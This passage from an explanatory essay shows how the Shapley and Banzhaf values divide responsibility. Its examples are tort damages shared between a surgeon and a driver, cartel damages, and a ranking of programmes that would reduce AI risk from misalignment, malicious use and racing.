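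Within these limits, a judge can take fault into account by giving the wrongdoers different weights. If the surgeon was grossly negligent and gets three times the driver's weight, the surgeon pays $30,000 and the driver $70,000. Ferey and Dehez argue that this matches the American Law Institute's guidance on tort law, which apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility. Dehez and Ferey had shown earlier, in *How to share joint liability* (2013), that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. The method therefore rules out some judgments and lets the court choose among the rest according to who it thinks was more at fault.

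Shares are especially helpful when either of two acts alone would have caused the whole harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In these cases it would have happened without either one, so neither defendant would be liable. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses the Shapley value to assess each wrongdoer's contribution in such cases. Because the Shapley value treats interchangeable wrongdoers equally, each of the two pays half the damages, which seems far better than holding neither liable.

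Companies that fixed prices together face a similar problem when their customers claim compensation. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the Shapley value is the best way to divide the payments among the companies. One of its requirements for a rule is that the result should not depend on the currency or on whether the companies count their sales in tons or kilograms.

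These divisions do less well as incentives, and Ferey and Dehez say they are more interested in fairness. Suppose the surgeon could have avoided the mistake by spending $30,000 on precautions. This would have been worthwhile, since the mistake caused $40,000 of damage. But a surgeon who expects to pay only $20,000 saves money by taking the risk. Charging each person for all the damage they could have prevented would correct this, but the driver would then owe $100,000 and the surgeon $40,000, which is $40,000 more than the victim lost. Developers sharing the cost of insurance against an AI disaster would face the same conflict. If the risk came mainly from their combined behaviour, shares that exactly cover the premium would charge each developer for less risk than it could remove.

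### Planning before the order is known

If programmes against misalignment, malicious use and racing will all eventually succeed, and every order of success is equally likely, each cause's Shapley value equals the expected reduction in risk when that cause is eliminated. This is 10 points for misalignment and 5 for each of the other two. An agency that didn't yet know which programme would finish first could reasonably use these figures to predict what each would achieve.

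The agency still couldn't tell from these shares which programme to cancel. If the other two programmes are certain to succeed, cancelling the work on misalignment would leave 4 points of risk at the end, cancelling the work on malicious use would leave 2, and cancelling the work on racing would leave none. Racing's Shapley share is a quarter of the risk, but in this scenario its programme only makes the risk fall sooner. That could matter a great deal if misalignment took decades to solve, since the extra danger from racing would otherwise last until then.

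The assumption that success is certain is unlikely to hold for AI, so a planner could use the weighted Banzhaf value instead. If each of the other causes has a 90% chance of still being present when a programme succeeds, removing misalignment would reduce the risk by 16.1 points on average, removing racing by 10.3 and removing malicious use by 8.7. These figures are much closer to the present marginal effects than to the Shapley shares, and they put racing ahead of malicious use.
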